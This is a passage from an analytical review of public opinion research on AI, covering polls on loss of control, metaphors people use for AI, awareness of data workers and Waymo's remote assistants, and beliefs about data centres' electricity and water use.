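The German public leaned only mildly towards expecting a loss of control, since +20 is the first step above the middle of the scale. It leaned against expecting AI consciousness or AI that regards humans as a threat, the statements closest to AI having aims of its own. That fits the American interviews, where people talked about losing control without mentioning what AI might want. The averages cannot show whether the same people held these views together, because each participant rated only a random 15 of the 71 statements.

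Only one of these statements, "can recreate itself", concerns what AI depends on, and it is ambiguous. A program that copies its files to another computer recreates itself in one sense, but it still needs a computer that somebody built.

The public and the experts disagreed about how likely a loss of control was but largely agreed about how bad it would be. On a scale from negative to positive, the public rated it −45.8 and the experts −50.8. The experts' figures are rough, since only about 25 of them would have rated each statement, and Brauner and colleagues recruited them through their own contacts and published email addresses. About half of the specialists in Field's survey expected advanced AI to seek control, so it would be wrong to conclude that specialists in general dismiss the idea.

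The British survey of 2019 shows that the idea was familiar before chatbots, though it is too old to indicate what people think now. Cave and colleagues asked about the statement that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Of those surveyed, 44% had come across the idea, 30% thought it likely to come true and 16% thought it unlikely.

### What people compare AI to

Polls about the future may miss how people picture AI from day to day. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to find out. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the researchers recruited 12,933 Americans through Prolific, about a thousand a month, with four months missing because of technical problems. Participants gave their best metaphor for how AI works by completing the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". The researchers blocked copying and pasting, and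 discarded 276 answers that read too much like ChatGPT's. The final dataset had about 11,800 answers.

The researchers then grouped the answers, first using a language model to turn each metaphor into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. A second program sorted these into 50 clusters and left out about a fifth that did not fit. The researchers read the clusters and merged those that expressed the same idea, which gave 20 groups. For example, they put a chef combining ingredients with other images of putting things together. Finally, they added each leftover metaphor to the nearest group if it was close enough. About 10% remained ungrouped.

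| Share of metaphors | Groups |
|---|---|
| 10% each | Tool, brain |
| 9% | Search engine |
| 8% each | Assistant, robot |
| 7% | Computer |
| 5% each | Library, force that shapes the future |
| 4% each | Genie, mirror, child |
| 3% each | Synthesiser (something that combines materials), teacher |
| 2% each | Friend, lifeform, animal, unexplored realm |
| 1% each | God, folklore character |
| 0.5% | Thief |

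No single picture of AI dominates. Adding up the groups that sound uncontrollable would not show how many people hold this view, because their contents are too mixed. Cheng and colleagues describe the lifeform group as potentially beyond human control, yet one of their examples is a tree of knowledge that keeps growing. The genie group includes fortune tellers, who only answer questions. The robot group includes both the Terminator and a machine that "tries to think" but has no feelings. The animal group includes dogs learning tricks, though one person chose "a tame wolf" because it could turn dangerous. The question also asked how AI works, not what it might do one day, so people who fear losing control of it later had little reason to say so.

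To track change over time, the researchers scored how human-like each metaphor was, using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". A teacher counts as human-like because "He is a teacher" sounds more natural than "It is a teacher". They scored warmth and competence by comparing each metaphor with lists of words that people associate with those qualities or their opposites. Over the period, human-like metaphors became 34% more common and average warmth rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. More people compared AI to teachers, friends and assistants, and fewer to computers, search engines and mirrors.

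This is a shift away from seeing AI as an object, but not obviously towards fearing it, since an assistant is human-like but takes orders. Participants whose metaphors portrayed AI as warmer and more competent trusted it more and were more willing to use it. Human-like metaphors also went with slightly more trust, while the few participants who called AI a thief trusted it much less. The metaphors moderately improved the researchers' predictions. Age, sex, ethnicity, use of AI tools and survey date accounted for 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphor groups and the three scores raised this to 21%. For willingness to use AI, the figure rose from 10% to 18%.

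People who already trust AI may choose kinder comparisons, so these findings don't show that picturing AI as a friend makes people trust it. The link between human-like metaphors and trust also varies between groups. Women gave more human-like metaphors than men and trusted AI less, while non-white participants gave more human-like metaphors than white participants and trusted it more.

### Holding the tool and agent views together

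Many people treat AI as a tool in one situation and as something more in another. Tabitha, a 28-year-old from Indiana who spoke to Independent Center, has given her chatbot a name, calls it "he" and finds it useful. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that 72% of American adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. People were much less comfortable with AI when it made decisions about them. Those attitudes are consistent, since the same program can draft a letter for someone and also turn down their loan.

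Answers about war follow a similar pattern. People who spoke to Slingshot Strategies leaned against using AI in war in general. But when the firm told them that the American military had used AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, more supported this than opposed it, and some distinguished software that analyses data from software that makes decisions. The wording may have increased support, because the firm stressed that identifying targets at such a pace "would not have been possible without AI" and did not mention mistakes.

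Some people give mixed answers about AI because they expect it to change. In YouGov's 2026 poll, 10% thought AI was already more intelligent than people, and another 44% thought it was likely to become so. Someone in that 44% can reasonably regard today's AI as a tool and still expect people to lose control of a later version.

Others use "tool" to describe what AI ought to be. A man aged 25 to 34 told YouGov's interviewer that "Keeping AI as a tool helps ensure humans stay in control of outcomes". He evidently thinks AI could become something else if people let it. This makes agreement with the tool view in Eom and colleagues' survey harder to interpret, because some respondents may have been stating a condition they want companies to meet.

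Rochel said that "we" would be unable to control AI and also that elites would be running it. Taken literally, the two statements contradict each other, because if elites run AI, then somebody controls it. She probably meant that people like her would have no say. Some of the 63% who thought that "humans" would lose control of AI may have meant the same.

People seem much more confident about their own devices. In June 2026, 79% of registered voters said that they controlled technology and 20% that it controlled them, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026). The split was nearly the same almost 30 years ago. The question was about technology in general, so voters who feel in control of their phones may still doubt that anyone can stop an AI company. Pollsters could separate these beliefs by asking who would lose control: the user, the public,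 the government or the company that built the system.

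## What people know about the workers behind AI

People with the industry view care more about who gains from AI and who is harmed by it than about whether it obeys its makers. In May 2024, 97 Kenyan data labellers, content moderators and other AI workers expressed that view in an open letter to President Joe Biden. They wrote that American technology companies "are systemically abusing and exploiting African workers", whose conditions "amount to modern-day slavery". According to ICCR, a coalition of investors that presses companies on social issues, they asked Biden to ensure that American courts could hold the companies to account.

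An essay published by the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, makes a similar case. It describes AI as a technology that "takes its cues from humans" and attributes any harm it does to companies' deliberate decisions in pursuit of record profits. Someone with the tool view could agree that people direct AI. But the respondents who told Rethink Priorities that people control AI found this reassuring, while critics of the industry see it as the whole problem because they distrust the people in charge.

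For people other than workers and critics, some of the best evidence concerns driverless cars. In a survey of 4,631 American adults described in KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026), about 85% expected the cars to lead to job losses. Some 46% expected them to widen the gap between rich and poor, and 6% expected them to narrow it. Behram Wali, who led the analysis, concluded that many people judge the technology by "who benefits and who bears the costs". Newsmax's *Most Americans Don't Trust Driverless Cars* (2026) dates the answers to late 2021. They also concern workers whom AI might replace rather than those it depends on and, if anything, people who fear for drivers' jobs expect AI to need fewer people.

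American data workers belong to both groups. CWA, a communications workers' union, surveyed them and found that 52% believed they were training AI to replace other workers' jobs, while 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. These workers know from their work that AI needs human labour, but the 36% would have good reason to doubt that it will always need people to do their job.

### Where people place the human work in a chatbot

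In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm, asked 2,301 American adults how chatbots work. Punya Mishra, an education researcher at Arizona State University, analysed the full published dataset in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). He reports that 86% knew that a chatbot writes text and answers questions, but far fewer knew how it does this.

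The table gives his figures, which have a margin of error of about three percentage points. The survey included no questions about workers, so the last two columns are an interpretation of what each answer implies.

| Answer | Share | Whose work it implies | If those people stopped work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When a chatbot replies, it ...** | | | |
| looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | Whoever wrote and stored the entries | Answers would go out of date |
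| guesses the next words from patterns it learned | 28% | Nobody in particular | The answer implies nothing either way |
| follows a script of prewritten replies | 21% | Whoever wrote the script | It could not deal with new questions |
| passes on what a person in the background writes | 6% | Staff at work at that moment | It would stop at once |
| **It learned to write because ...** | | | |
| it read huge amounts of text | 39% | Authors of books, websites and articles | It would carry on |
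| programmers wrote down rules | 33% | Programmers | It would carry on under the old rules |
| people typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% | People much like data workers | It would carry on with the old answers |

The answers about learning add up to 95%, and Mishra does not explain the other 5%.

The most common picture of AI, a database, includes many people, but they are authors and archivists rather than anyone who works on AI. Regular chatbot users in the United States and India gave similar accounts in interviews for *Where Information Comes From*, by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation. One said chatbots were "nothing but a library" of information that humans had stored. Mishra worries that people who think this way will trust chatbots too much. He may be right, since a library suggests that somebody chose the books and an "exact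 answer" suggests that somebody checked it.

Several people who rejected the extinction warning took the tool view, saying that AI does only what people program it to do, but it was unclear whether they meant this literally. In the Searchlight sample, a third believed that programmers had written rules for how chatbots write, and a fifth believed that chatbots follow a script. These were different respondents, so the match is only suggestive, but it makes it more plausible that people meant the claim literally. This is especially so for older people, who were the most likely to choose the answer about programmers' rules.

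Probably fewer than 6% of people believe that a person writes each reply. In the same survey, 5% said that chatbots mainly play video games and another 5% said that they mainly control robots. Some respondents in any survey guess or click without reading, and that alone could account for much of the 6%. Mishra found that that share was much the same in every demographic group, which is what careless clicking would tend to produce.

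Mishra counts "people typed in answers to millions of questions" as a mistake because chatbots learn mostly from existing text. But it is the only option that comes close to describing data work, since data workers do write sample replies for chatbots to imitate. A respondent who had read about these workers might well have chosen it, while another who knew just as much might have chosen the option about reading text, because that is the larger part of the process. The 23% figure therefore doesn't indicate how many people have heard of data workers.

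Correct answers don't show that people know about the workers either, since someone can know that a chatbot guesses the next word without knowing that people were paid to rate its guesses. Using chatbots doesn't seem to teach people much about what happens when one replies. Among regular users, 27% chose word-guessing and 44% chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample, although frequent users did better on the question about learning.

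### How little pollsters have asked about data work

A person might believe that AI is secretly people, that people trained it, or that it would stop without them. These beliefs are easy to confuse, but they are about different workers and different times. Someone who thinks AI is secretly people thinks it is partly a fraud, with hidden staff doing what the company says its software does. Knowing that people trained a system involves no deception and doesn't imply that people still work on it, since the labellers may have moved on to other jobs long ago. Someone who believes AI would stop without people could be thinking only of electricians and repair staff, and may never have heard of labelling.

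The Searchlight survey roughly measured how many people believe that secret staff work behind AI. No national poll appears to have asked people whether they know about data labelling, or whether they think a chatbot would stop running if its workers stopped working.

Many writers nevertheless treat the public's ignorance as a fact. GIZ (2026), the German government's development agency, calls data workers and content moderators a "largely hidden workforce". Oxford Economics, a consultancy, said that data workers were largely unseen by the public and thought that this led to misunderstandings about how the AI industry works, according to *AI contract workers seldom recognised but have growing importance, report says* (Combs, 2025). They are very likely right that the workers are largely unseen, because customers never meet them. But this doesn't show that the public is unaware of them, since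 plenty of people know that there are garment workers in Bangladesh without ever having seen one.

"Data work" covers different jobs, and people may know about one but not another. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* distinguishes workers who label general material, some of it horrific, from experts who label material in their own field. A person who has read about moderators traumatised by violent videos may never have heard of a doctor who is paid to mark a chatbot's medical answers. Pollsters who asked only whether "humans help to train AI" would miss that difference, and many respondents would probably say yes because it sounds likely.

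Interviews could show what people know without prompting them, but researchers have mostly used them to ask about the technology itself. *I Don't Know, Is AI Also Used in Airbags?* (Alizadeh, Stevens and Esau, 2021) drew on 50 interviews that students conducted for a university course. The students asked people how they would explain AI to a friend, which examples they could name, what they had said about it to others, and what they would expect of a door or a bank account that contained AI. Interviewees' ideas of AI ranged from a simple automated device to a "self-learning superpower". None of the four questions was about who makes AI or works on it, so an interviewee's failure to mention these workers would be weak evidence of not knowing about them.

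People may also need to know that a product uses AI before they can wonder about the workers behind it. Alizadeh and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 3,804 consumers in which 90% knew that voice assistants use AI, but almost a third did not think of social media as based on it. Much content moderation happens on social media. Awareness of AI has probably risen since 2020.

Knowledge of data work might matter politically, because voters are unlikely to demand better conditions for workers they have never heard of. UCLA Anderson Review, a business school's research magazine, quotes an estimate that median pay on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, is $1.77 an hour. It adds that concern about such workers has not yet led to any legislation. This may be because the public knows little about them, or because many of them live in other countries and cannot vote where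 the companies are based.

### Experiments on revealing human work

No published experiment seems to have tested how learning about data workers affects people's trust in AI, their view of its capabilities, their sense of whether the company behaves fairly and their support for new labour rules.

A 2023 online experiment by Cheng Chen and S. Shyam Sundar, cited in *The Consensus Trap* (2026), tested how labelling quality and bias in an AI system's performance affect users' trust in the system. Participants can learn that labels are reliable without learning what the labellers earned or whether the system still needs them. Another online experiment, listed in *The Glamorisation of Unpaid Labour* (2023), concerned the assurance that humans are "still in the decision loop". Those humans are supervisors, and the public may well feel differently about a supervisor who can overrule a machine than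 about a labeller paid by the task.

Research on art made with AI is more directly about who gets the credit. According to *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), Epstein and colleagues found in 2020 that describing an AI as an "agent" moved some credit and responsibility from the artist to the developer of the technology, even when the artist had made the final choice of images. *Co-creation and ownership for AI radio* (2022) reports from the same research that people also differ in how far they see AI as a tool or an agent before anyone describes it to them, and that this is associated with differences in how they divide credit among the humans involved. So seeing AI as an agent can shift attention from some of the people involved to others.

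*What Makes Creation Human?* also reports a 2025 finding by Formosa and colleagues that people gave a human creator less credit the more help the creator had. This did not depend entirely on whether the helper was a person or an AI. If the same applied to machines, learning about data workers would make AI seem less capable. It might also make AI seem more trustworthy, because somebody had checked its answers, but both of these are guesses. To separate such effects from sympathy, researchers could have some participants read about badly paid workers in a different industry rather than about data workers. If that passage increased support for strict rules on AI companies just as much, the effect would not have come from learning what AI depends on.

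### The people who help driverless cars

At a US Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Mauricio Peña, the chief safety officer of Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, confirmed to Senator Ed Markey that some of the workers who give Waymo's cars remote help are in the Philippines. The workers' existence was already known, but the hearing added confirmation that some were overseas. Phil Koopman points out in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo had previously compared these workers to a friend whom the car can phone.

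The exchange went viral, and many people misunderstood it. Hawkins reports in *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral* that many publications and social media accounts took Peña to mean that people abroad were driving the cars. Some posts claimed that workers in the Philippines were secretly controlling the cars, according to *No, remote operators in the Philippines are not ‘controlling’ Waymo robotaxis* (2026). The Indian broadcaster NDTV told its readers that the taxis can switch to "remote drivers", then said in the next paragraph that these workers do not steer.

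Waymo gave its own account in a letter to Markey. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time, half in the United States and half in the Philippines. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends one of them a request for advice, such as a path around an obstacle, and the exchange usually lasts seconds. The assistants do not steer or brake. Waymo has a tool that lets a separate, American team move a stranded car off a highway at two miles an hour, but when it wrote the letter, it had used the tool only in training.

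If this is accurate, the posts about secret drivers were false. But Koopman, who studies the safety of driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that Waymo has remote drivers "in a very real sense", even if they don't operate the cars continuously. Two incidents support him by showing that an assistant can decide what a car does without steering it. Waymo blamed an assistant's wrong prompt when one of its cars ran a red light in 2024. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, federal investigators also found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus displaying its stop sign after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

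It is harder to say whether the cars would stop without these people. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to reach a safe state, typically by pulling over, if they cannot contact an assistant in time. They also said their cars can drive safely without remote help. Both statements could be true if the cars rarely need help, but all seven companies that Markey asked refused to say how often they do. So even a well-informed passenger cannot know how much a driverless taxi depends on people.

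Markey's office calls the practice "largely unknown to the public", again without a survey to support this. The senator's complaint at the hearing was partly about labour. The Blaze's *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate* quotes him as saying that a taxi losing out to Uber was one thing, but "It's another thing when the jobs just go completely overseas". This is the industry view again, and it would apply whether the workers were steering the cars or only advising them.

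Viral posts show what caught people's attention, but not what most of the public concluded, and pollsters did little to find out. Two weeks after the hearing, 71% of 5,119 American adults told Pew they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43% who would be "not at all comfortable". Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports no question about remote assistants. The figure cannot be attributed to the hearing, because unease was already widespread. In the 2021 survey that Wali analysed, 62% said they probably or definitely would not want to ride in a driverless car.

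The news could have pushed opinion either way. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey by Cox Automotive, a car-industry services company, in which 61% of people who had never taken a driverless taxi were not comfortable riding without a human driver. Some of them might be glad that a person is on call. Others might conclude that the cars are less capable than Waymo claims, or dislike that the person is thousands of miles away. Of those who had taken a ride, 83% thought better of the cars afterwards. But about one in five of Cox's respondents said they had taken one, compared with 5% in Pew's survey eight months earlier. The service's growth is unlikely to explain all of that difference, so Cox's sample may contain unusually many people who like new technology or live where the taxis operate.

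YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during the year, while more of them considered using it. News of the remote assistants may have contributed to the worse impression, but so may a January collision in which a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica.

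## What people believe about AI's electricity, water and data centres

Pollsters have hardly asked the public about data labelling, but since late 2025 they have often asked about data centres. The answers relate to three beliefs that are easy to confuse: that AI uses a lot of power, that it raises people's bills, and that it would stop without power. Only the last is about what AI depends on, and none of the three implies the others. A pocket calculator uses almost no electricity but still stops when its battery runs out. A new factory that uses a tiny share of the country's electricity can still raise its neighbours' bills if the local grid needs new lines.

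### How many people have heard of data centres

Pew first asked Americans about data centres in January 2026, when 25% of 8,512 adults said they had heard or read a lot about them, 50% a little and 25% nothing at all (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026, *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas*).

These figures could support opposite headlines, because people who have heard "a little" about data centres can count either as having heard of them or as having heard little or nothing. In Pew's survey, half of Americans were in this group. Gramlich and colleagues emphasised that three-quarters of Americans had heard of data centres. A month earlier, Navigator Research, a polling firm aligned with the Democrats, had found that a majority had heard little or nothing about them, according to E&E News' *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds*.

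Awareness has probably grown since January. In three polls of voters reported in Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026), the share "very aware" of data-centre construction rose from 37% in February to 42% in March and 45% in May. In June 2026, Ipsos (2026) asked 4,531 adults, on behalf of Reuters, how much they had heard about debates over building data centres, and 31% said a lot, 46% a little and 23% nothing. That question was about the debates rather than the buildings, so it is a poor guide to change since January.

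CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reported in June 2026 that most Americans felt they didn't know a lot about data centres, but most expected them to harm the environment and local resources. Pew had found a similar mix of uncertainty and pessimism in January, though people were more hopeful about their effect on jobs and taxes.

| Effect of data centres on ... | Mostly bad | Mostly good | Neither, or not sure | Mostly bad, among those who had heard a lot | Mostly bad, among those who had heard a little |
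|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 4% | 31% | 63% | 48% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 6% | 31% | 67% | 42% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 6% | 39% | 51% | 35% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 25% | 34% | 26% | 16% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 23% | 39% | 23% | 13% |

The first three columns of figures are percentages of all adults, including the quarter who had heard nothing. Among the rest, 53% thought data centres were bad for the environment and 50% thought they were bad for home energy costs, according to the detailed results from Pew Research Center (2026).

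People who had heard a lot about data centres were more negative on every item. News coverage may have persuaded them, or people who already disliked data centres may have followed the news more closely. General attitudes to the environment probably matter too. Among liberal Democrats, 66% called data centres bad for the environment, compared with 38% of moderate and conservative Democrats. Adults under 30 were about twice as likely to say so as those aged 65 and over (54% against 26%). Differences in what these groups know about data centres are unlikely to explain gaps that large.

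These answers also don't show that people connect data centres with AI. Pew asked about the effects of data centres in general, not only those used for AI. Reuters/Ipsos told respondents, before asking for their opinions, that data centres hold equipment "needed to run" AI, streaming and cloud storage, so their answers can't show who already knew this.

A list of public concerns about AI compiled as recently as October 2025 left out electricity, water and data centres. For the study reported in Travis M.'s *What concerns people about AI?*, a team at the website Clearer Thinking searched the internet for complaints about AI and reduced them to 16 concerns, ranging from deepfakes and scams to the possibility that AI itself might suffer. 403 Americans then rated how much each one worried them. Travis M. acknowledges the gap and says that the environmental and local effects of data centres became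 more prominent in public discussion during the study.

The list is based on what the researchers noticed online, so it doesn't show what the public would have said. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports a 2025 poll by the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), in which 72% were at least somewhat concerned about AI's environmental impact and 41% at least very concerned. Many people were evidently ready to express concern when a pollster raised the subject, even if they seldom brought it up themselves.

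### Whether people think AI raises their bills

Pollsters have measured the belief about bills better than the other two. Pew, Ipsos and Climate Power (2026), an American climate campaign group, all asked people about their own future bills. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) describes a poll by researchers at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for which YouGov interviewed 1,000 people in November 2025.

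| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gramlich and colleagues | Data centres are mostly bad for home energy costs | 38% |
| Climate Power | My energy bills will rise as AI leads to more data centres | Nearly 60% |
| Harvard and MIT, in Axios | A data centre would raise local electricity prices "a lot" or "somewhat" | About 67% |
| Ipsos | I am concerned that the electricity AI requires could make electricity more expensive | 77% |

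Differences in question wording probably account for most of the range from 38% to 77%, though opinion may also have shifted a little between November and June. Pew's figure is low partly because the total includes people who had never heard of data centres, and because another 21% of adults said they were not sure. The Harvard and MIT researchers asked about a data centre in the respondent's own area, where an effect on prices is easier to imagine. Ipsos asked whether people were concerned about a price rise, not whether they expected one.

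The Ipsos figure may also reflect a good deal of general unease about AI. In the same set of questions, 75% were concerned that AI would eliminate jobs in some professions and 73% were concerned about its increased use, close to the 77% for electricity. Travis M. found that people who were worried about one of the 16 issues tended to be worried about the others, and that a single underlying level of concern accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. The Ipsos respondents did distinguish between issues to some extent. Only 53% were concerned that AI would put them or someone in their household out of work, and more were "very concerned" about electricity prices (48%) than about jobs in general (41%).

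Many people worry about electricity prices, but when Ipsos also asked which everyday expense Congress should prioritise, 4% chose electricity, compared with 26% for healthcare, 21% for housing and 17% for food. Respondents could choose only one, so many of those worried about their electricity bill may have been more worried about another expense, such as rent.

### How much electricity people think AI uses

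People can worry about AI's electricity use without knowing how large it is. In the University of Chicago poll, Americans were more concerned about AI's environmental impact than about that of other industries associated with high emissions. Democrats and Republicans also came closer to agreeing about AI than about any of the other industries.

A ranking by electricity use would look different. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at the University of Cambridge estimated that AI uses 14% of data centres' energy, far less than everyday services such as email, databases and video streaming. If data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, AI's share would be roughly 0.2%, though it has probably risen since. The school also noted that industry, transport, appliances and air conditioning would each add more to electricity demand by 2030 than data centres. People who worry most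 about AI are not necessarily wrong about these quantities, since they may be thinking about how fast AI is growing, or may consider its electricity use less justified than that of a steelworks.

Researchers have rarely asked people to estimate how much electricity AI uses, and nobody appears to have asked a national sample. The most useful study, *From Perception to Action* (Patkar, Rani and colleagues, 2026), surveyed only 77 people in the spring of 2025, mostly academics, software developers and students reached through mailing lists, LinkedIn and emails. About 95% said they were at least somewhat aware of AI's energy use.

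One question was how many ChatGPT prompts, or typed requests, use as much electricity as fully charging an iPhone 14. The researchers' answer is 30 to 40, based on their estimate that a prompt uses 0.30 to 0.40 watt-hours (a watt-hour is a thousandth of a kilowatt-hour). A full charge is therefore about 12 watt-hours (40 × 0.30). Dividing 12 by a respondent's answer gives the watt-hours per prompt which that answer implies. The last column compares this figure with 0.35 watt-hours, the midpoint of the researchers' range.

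| Prompts per phone charge | Share of respondents | Implied electricity per prompt | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22% | 0.6 Wh | 1.7 times too high |
| 50 | 25% | 0.24 Wh | 1.5 times too low |
| 100 | 26% | 0.12 Wh | 3 times too low |
| 1,000 | 21% | 0.012 Wh | About 30 times too low |
| 10,000 | 6% | 0.0012 Wh | About 300 times too low |

On these figures, 53% of respondents thought a prompt used a third of the true amount or less. This doesn't show that people in general underestimate what a prompt uses, because the correct answer does not seem to have been among the five choices, and most of the choices were too high. Someone picking at random would have chosen 100 or more 60% of the time. Respondents' estimates differed by as much as a factor of 500.

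Research on household appliances gives some reason to expect the opposite. *Consumers' perceptions of energy use and energy savings*, a review of 14 studies, found that people tend to overestimate the electricity used by low-energy appliances and underestimate the electricity used by high-energy ones. Nearly 300 AI prompts use only as much electricity as a 100-watt light bulb does in an hour. If the same tendency applied to AI, people would overestimate the electricity used to answer one chatbot question and underestimate the electricity used by a large data centre.

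### Why it is hard to mark the answers

Patkar and colleagues also asked how much energy a ChatGPT query uses compared with a Google search. Of the 77 respondents, 37 said five times as much, 25 said ten times and six said twice. Two said the same amount, two said less and five didn't know. The researchers conclude that 68 respondents (88.3%) misjudged AI's energy use. But they put the true ratio at nearly ten, so the 25 people who said ten times were about right. The 88.3% appears to include those 25, since 68 is the total who said two, five or ten times.

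Using other researchers' figures would again change how the answers are marked. *How Hungry is AI?*, a 2025 comparison of the resources that different models use, gives a ratio of about 1.4. The more familiar ratio of ten corresponds to an older estimate of 3 watt-hours per query, which *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) criticises as misleading.

| Source of the estimate | ChatGPT query | Google search | Ratio |
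|---|---|---|---|
| Figure common in the news | 3 Wh | 0.3 Wh | 10 |
| Patkar and colleagues | 0.30–0.40 Wh | 0.04 Wh | 7.5–10 |
| *How Hungry is AI?* | 0.42 Wh | 0.30 Wh | 1.4 |
| Epoch AI, a research group, cited by the Bennett School of Public Policy | 0.3 Wh | 0.3 Wh | 1 |

If a ChatGPT query uses ten times as much electricity as a Google search, 25 of the 77 respondents were right, but only two were right if it uses the same amount. The three newer estimates largely agree about ChatGPT and differ mainly on the Google search, which was meant to be the familiar point of comparison. According to the Bennett School, the figure of 0.3 watt-hours for a search comes from a single 2009 blog post.

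Even for ChatGPT, energy use depends on what people ask it. *How Hungry is AI?* estimates that eight short queries a day use 3.73 watt-hours and eight medium-length ones use 9.71. *TokWatt* (2026), a new database of energy estimates for AI tasks, labels each estimate with what it includes and gives a range as well as a typical value. Survey respondents who are asked about "a prompt" have to guess what kind of prompt the researchers mean.

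People who give a wrong number may also be repeating what they have read. *Misinformation by Omission* examined 100 news articles that Google News listed in April 2025 for a search on ChatGPT's energy consumption. In 53 of them, journalists wrote that a query uses 3 watt-hours or ten times as much energy as a web search. In 75, they gave an estimate without mentioning any uncertainty or, in some cases, its source. Patkar and colleagues collected their answers in the same weeks, so some of the 25 people who said "ten times" may have remembered it from the news. But more people chose five times, which suggests that many were guessing.

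### What people believe about water

In May 2023, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 Americans whether they were aware that an average ChatGPT conversation requires about 16 ounces (half a litre) of water. *Most Americans don't realize ChatGPT conversations use water* reports that 10% said yes, 66% said no, and 25% chose "What's ChatGPT?". Someone who knew that data centres use water for cooling could still have said no because they had never heard the half-litre figure, or had heard it and doubted it. The headline, however, treats everyone who said no as unaware that ChatGPT uses water at all.

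There are reasons to doubt that one prompt uses a bottle of water. The blogger Masley, in *I might have found the specific way*, calculates that an average prompt in the United States uses 2.2 millilitres of water inside the data centre. At that rate, 16 ounces would cover about 215 prompts, although counting the water that power stations use would raise the water use per prompt. He also traces how the claim grew from early news reports, which said that 10 to 50 prompts used a bottle of water. In September 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that one short prompt to a newer model used a whole bottle. That calculation assumed 140 watt-hours of electricity per query, more than 300 times the estimate in *How Hungry is AI?*. Masley's calculations are his own, but the electricity assumption alone makes the bottle-per-prompt claim implausible.

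Water seems to be a smaller worry than electricity. When Caltech researchers asked Americans for their biggest environmental concern about data centres, more than 45% chose electricity use, 27% water use and 12% contaminated groundwater.

Residents who worry about their local water supply may be right even if data centres use little water across the state. Data centres in Texas may have used 0.13 billion gallons a day in 2025, about 6% of the 2.3 billion gallons that Texas homes use, according to Transformer's *We’re getting the argument about AI's environmental impact all wrong*. But the statewide figure is a poor guide to how one very large data centre would affect a town with a small aquifer.

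Many people seem open to changing their minds about data centres' water use. The Rainey Center reports that telling voters that modern data centres recycle water shifted support for the centres by a net 31 points. The pollsters supplied the claim and measured opinion in the same survey, so the effect could be much smaller once people heard an opponent's reply.

### What people picture, and whether they think it would stop

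People's drawings of AI might show whether they think of it as something physical, but no published study appears to have counted how often robots, brains, machines, buildings or workers appear in such drawings. In *Have You Ever Seen a Robot?*, Giang, Addimando and colleagues (2023) analysed drawings by 104 children aged 7 to 12, but they had asked the children about robots, so the drawings don't show whether the children think of AI as something physical.

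The best substitute is the set of metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected, in which brains, robots and computers were all common. Workers appeared only as metaphors for AI itself, such as an assistant or a teacher, and never as a group of people behind it. The library was the only building with its own group of metaphors, and it was a comparison with AI's knowledge rather than its physical location. No group was about data centres or a power supply. However, a question about how AI works is more likely to make people think of a brain than a power supply, and the researchers finished collecting answers well before data centres became a national political issue.

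*Where Does AI Leave a Footprint?* (2026) reports what children said and drew about the environmental costs of generative AI. One drawing traced the electricity that AI uses back to a power plant and then to renewable sources. But several children thought AI runs mainly on information from people. Minh, aged 8, said that "AI gets information as people type it on there", and explained separately that solar panels and wind turbines power the devices that contain it. Sofia, aged 10, knew that computers need energy and that somebody had made AI and taught it how to work, but said, "From there I think AI works on its own."

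Sofia's answer combines three ideas that surveys of adults usually treat separately: people made AI, its computer needs electricity, and AI itself now needs nobody. She could correctly say that the computer would stop without power and still not think that AI depends on electricity. Another child, Leo, tested an AI by telling it to "Use only 0 drops of water" and was surprised when its answer still used one drop.

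These children were taking part in sessions about AI's footprint, and after a tutorial they began to think about energy use beyond their own devices. Their drawings and remarks therefore don't show what they would have said without prompting, and adults may think differently.

None of the surveys of adults asked whether AI would stop without power. Pew asked about the effects of data centres, the University of Chicago and Caltech pollsters asked about concern, and Patkar and colleagues asked about quantities. The Reuters/Ipsos question came closest, but its wording presupposed that using AI requires electricity. The 77% who were concerned about prices accepted that premise or at least did not object to it, but their answers do not show that they believed people could stop AI by cutting off its electricity.

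Pollsters may have thought it too obvious to ask whether AI needs electricity. Most adults would presumably agree that computers do, but they may not know which computers AI runs on. Someone who thinks it runs on their phone might expect it to keep working in a power cut until the battery dies. Pollsters could learn more by asking whether ChatGPT would still answer on a fully charged phone if every data centre lost power. It would not, because the phone only passes messages to and from a data centre, although some smaller AI models do run on phones.

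## Whether seeing AI as an agent makes it seem more dangerous

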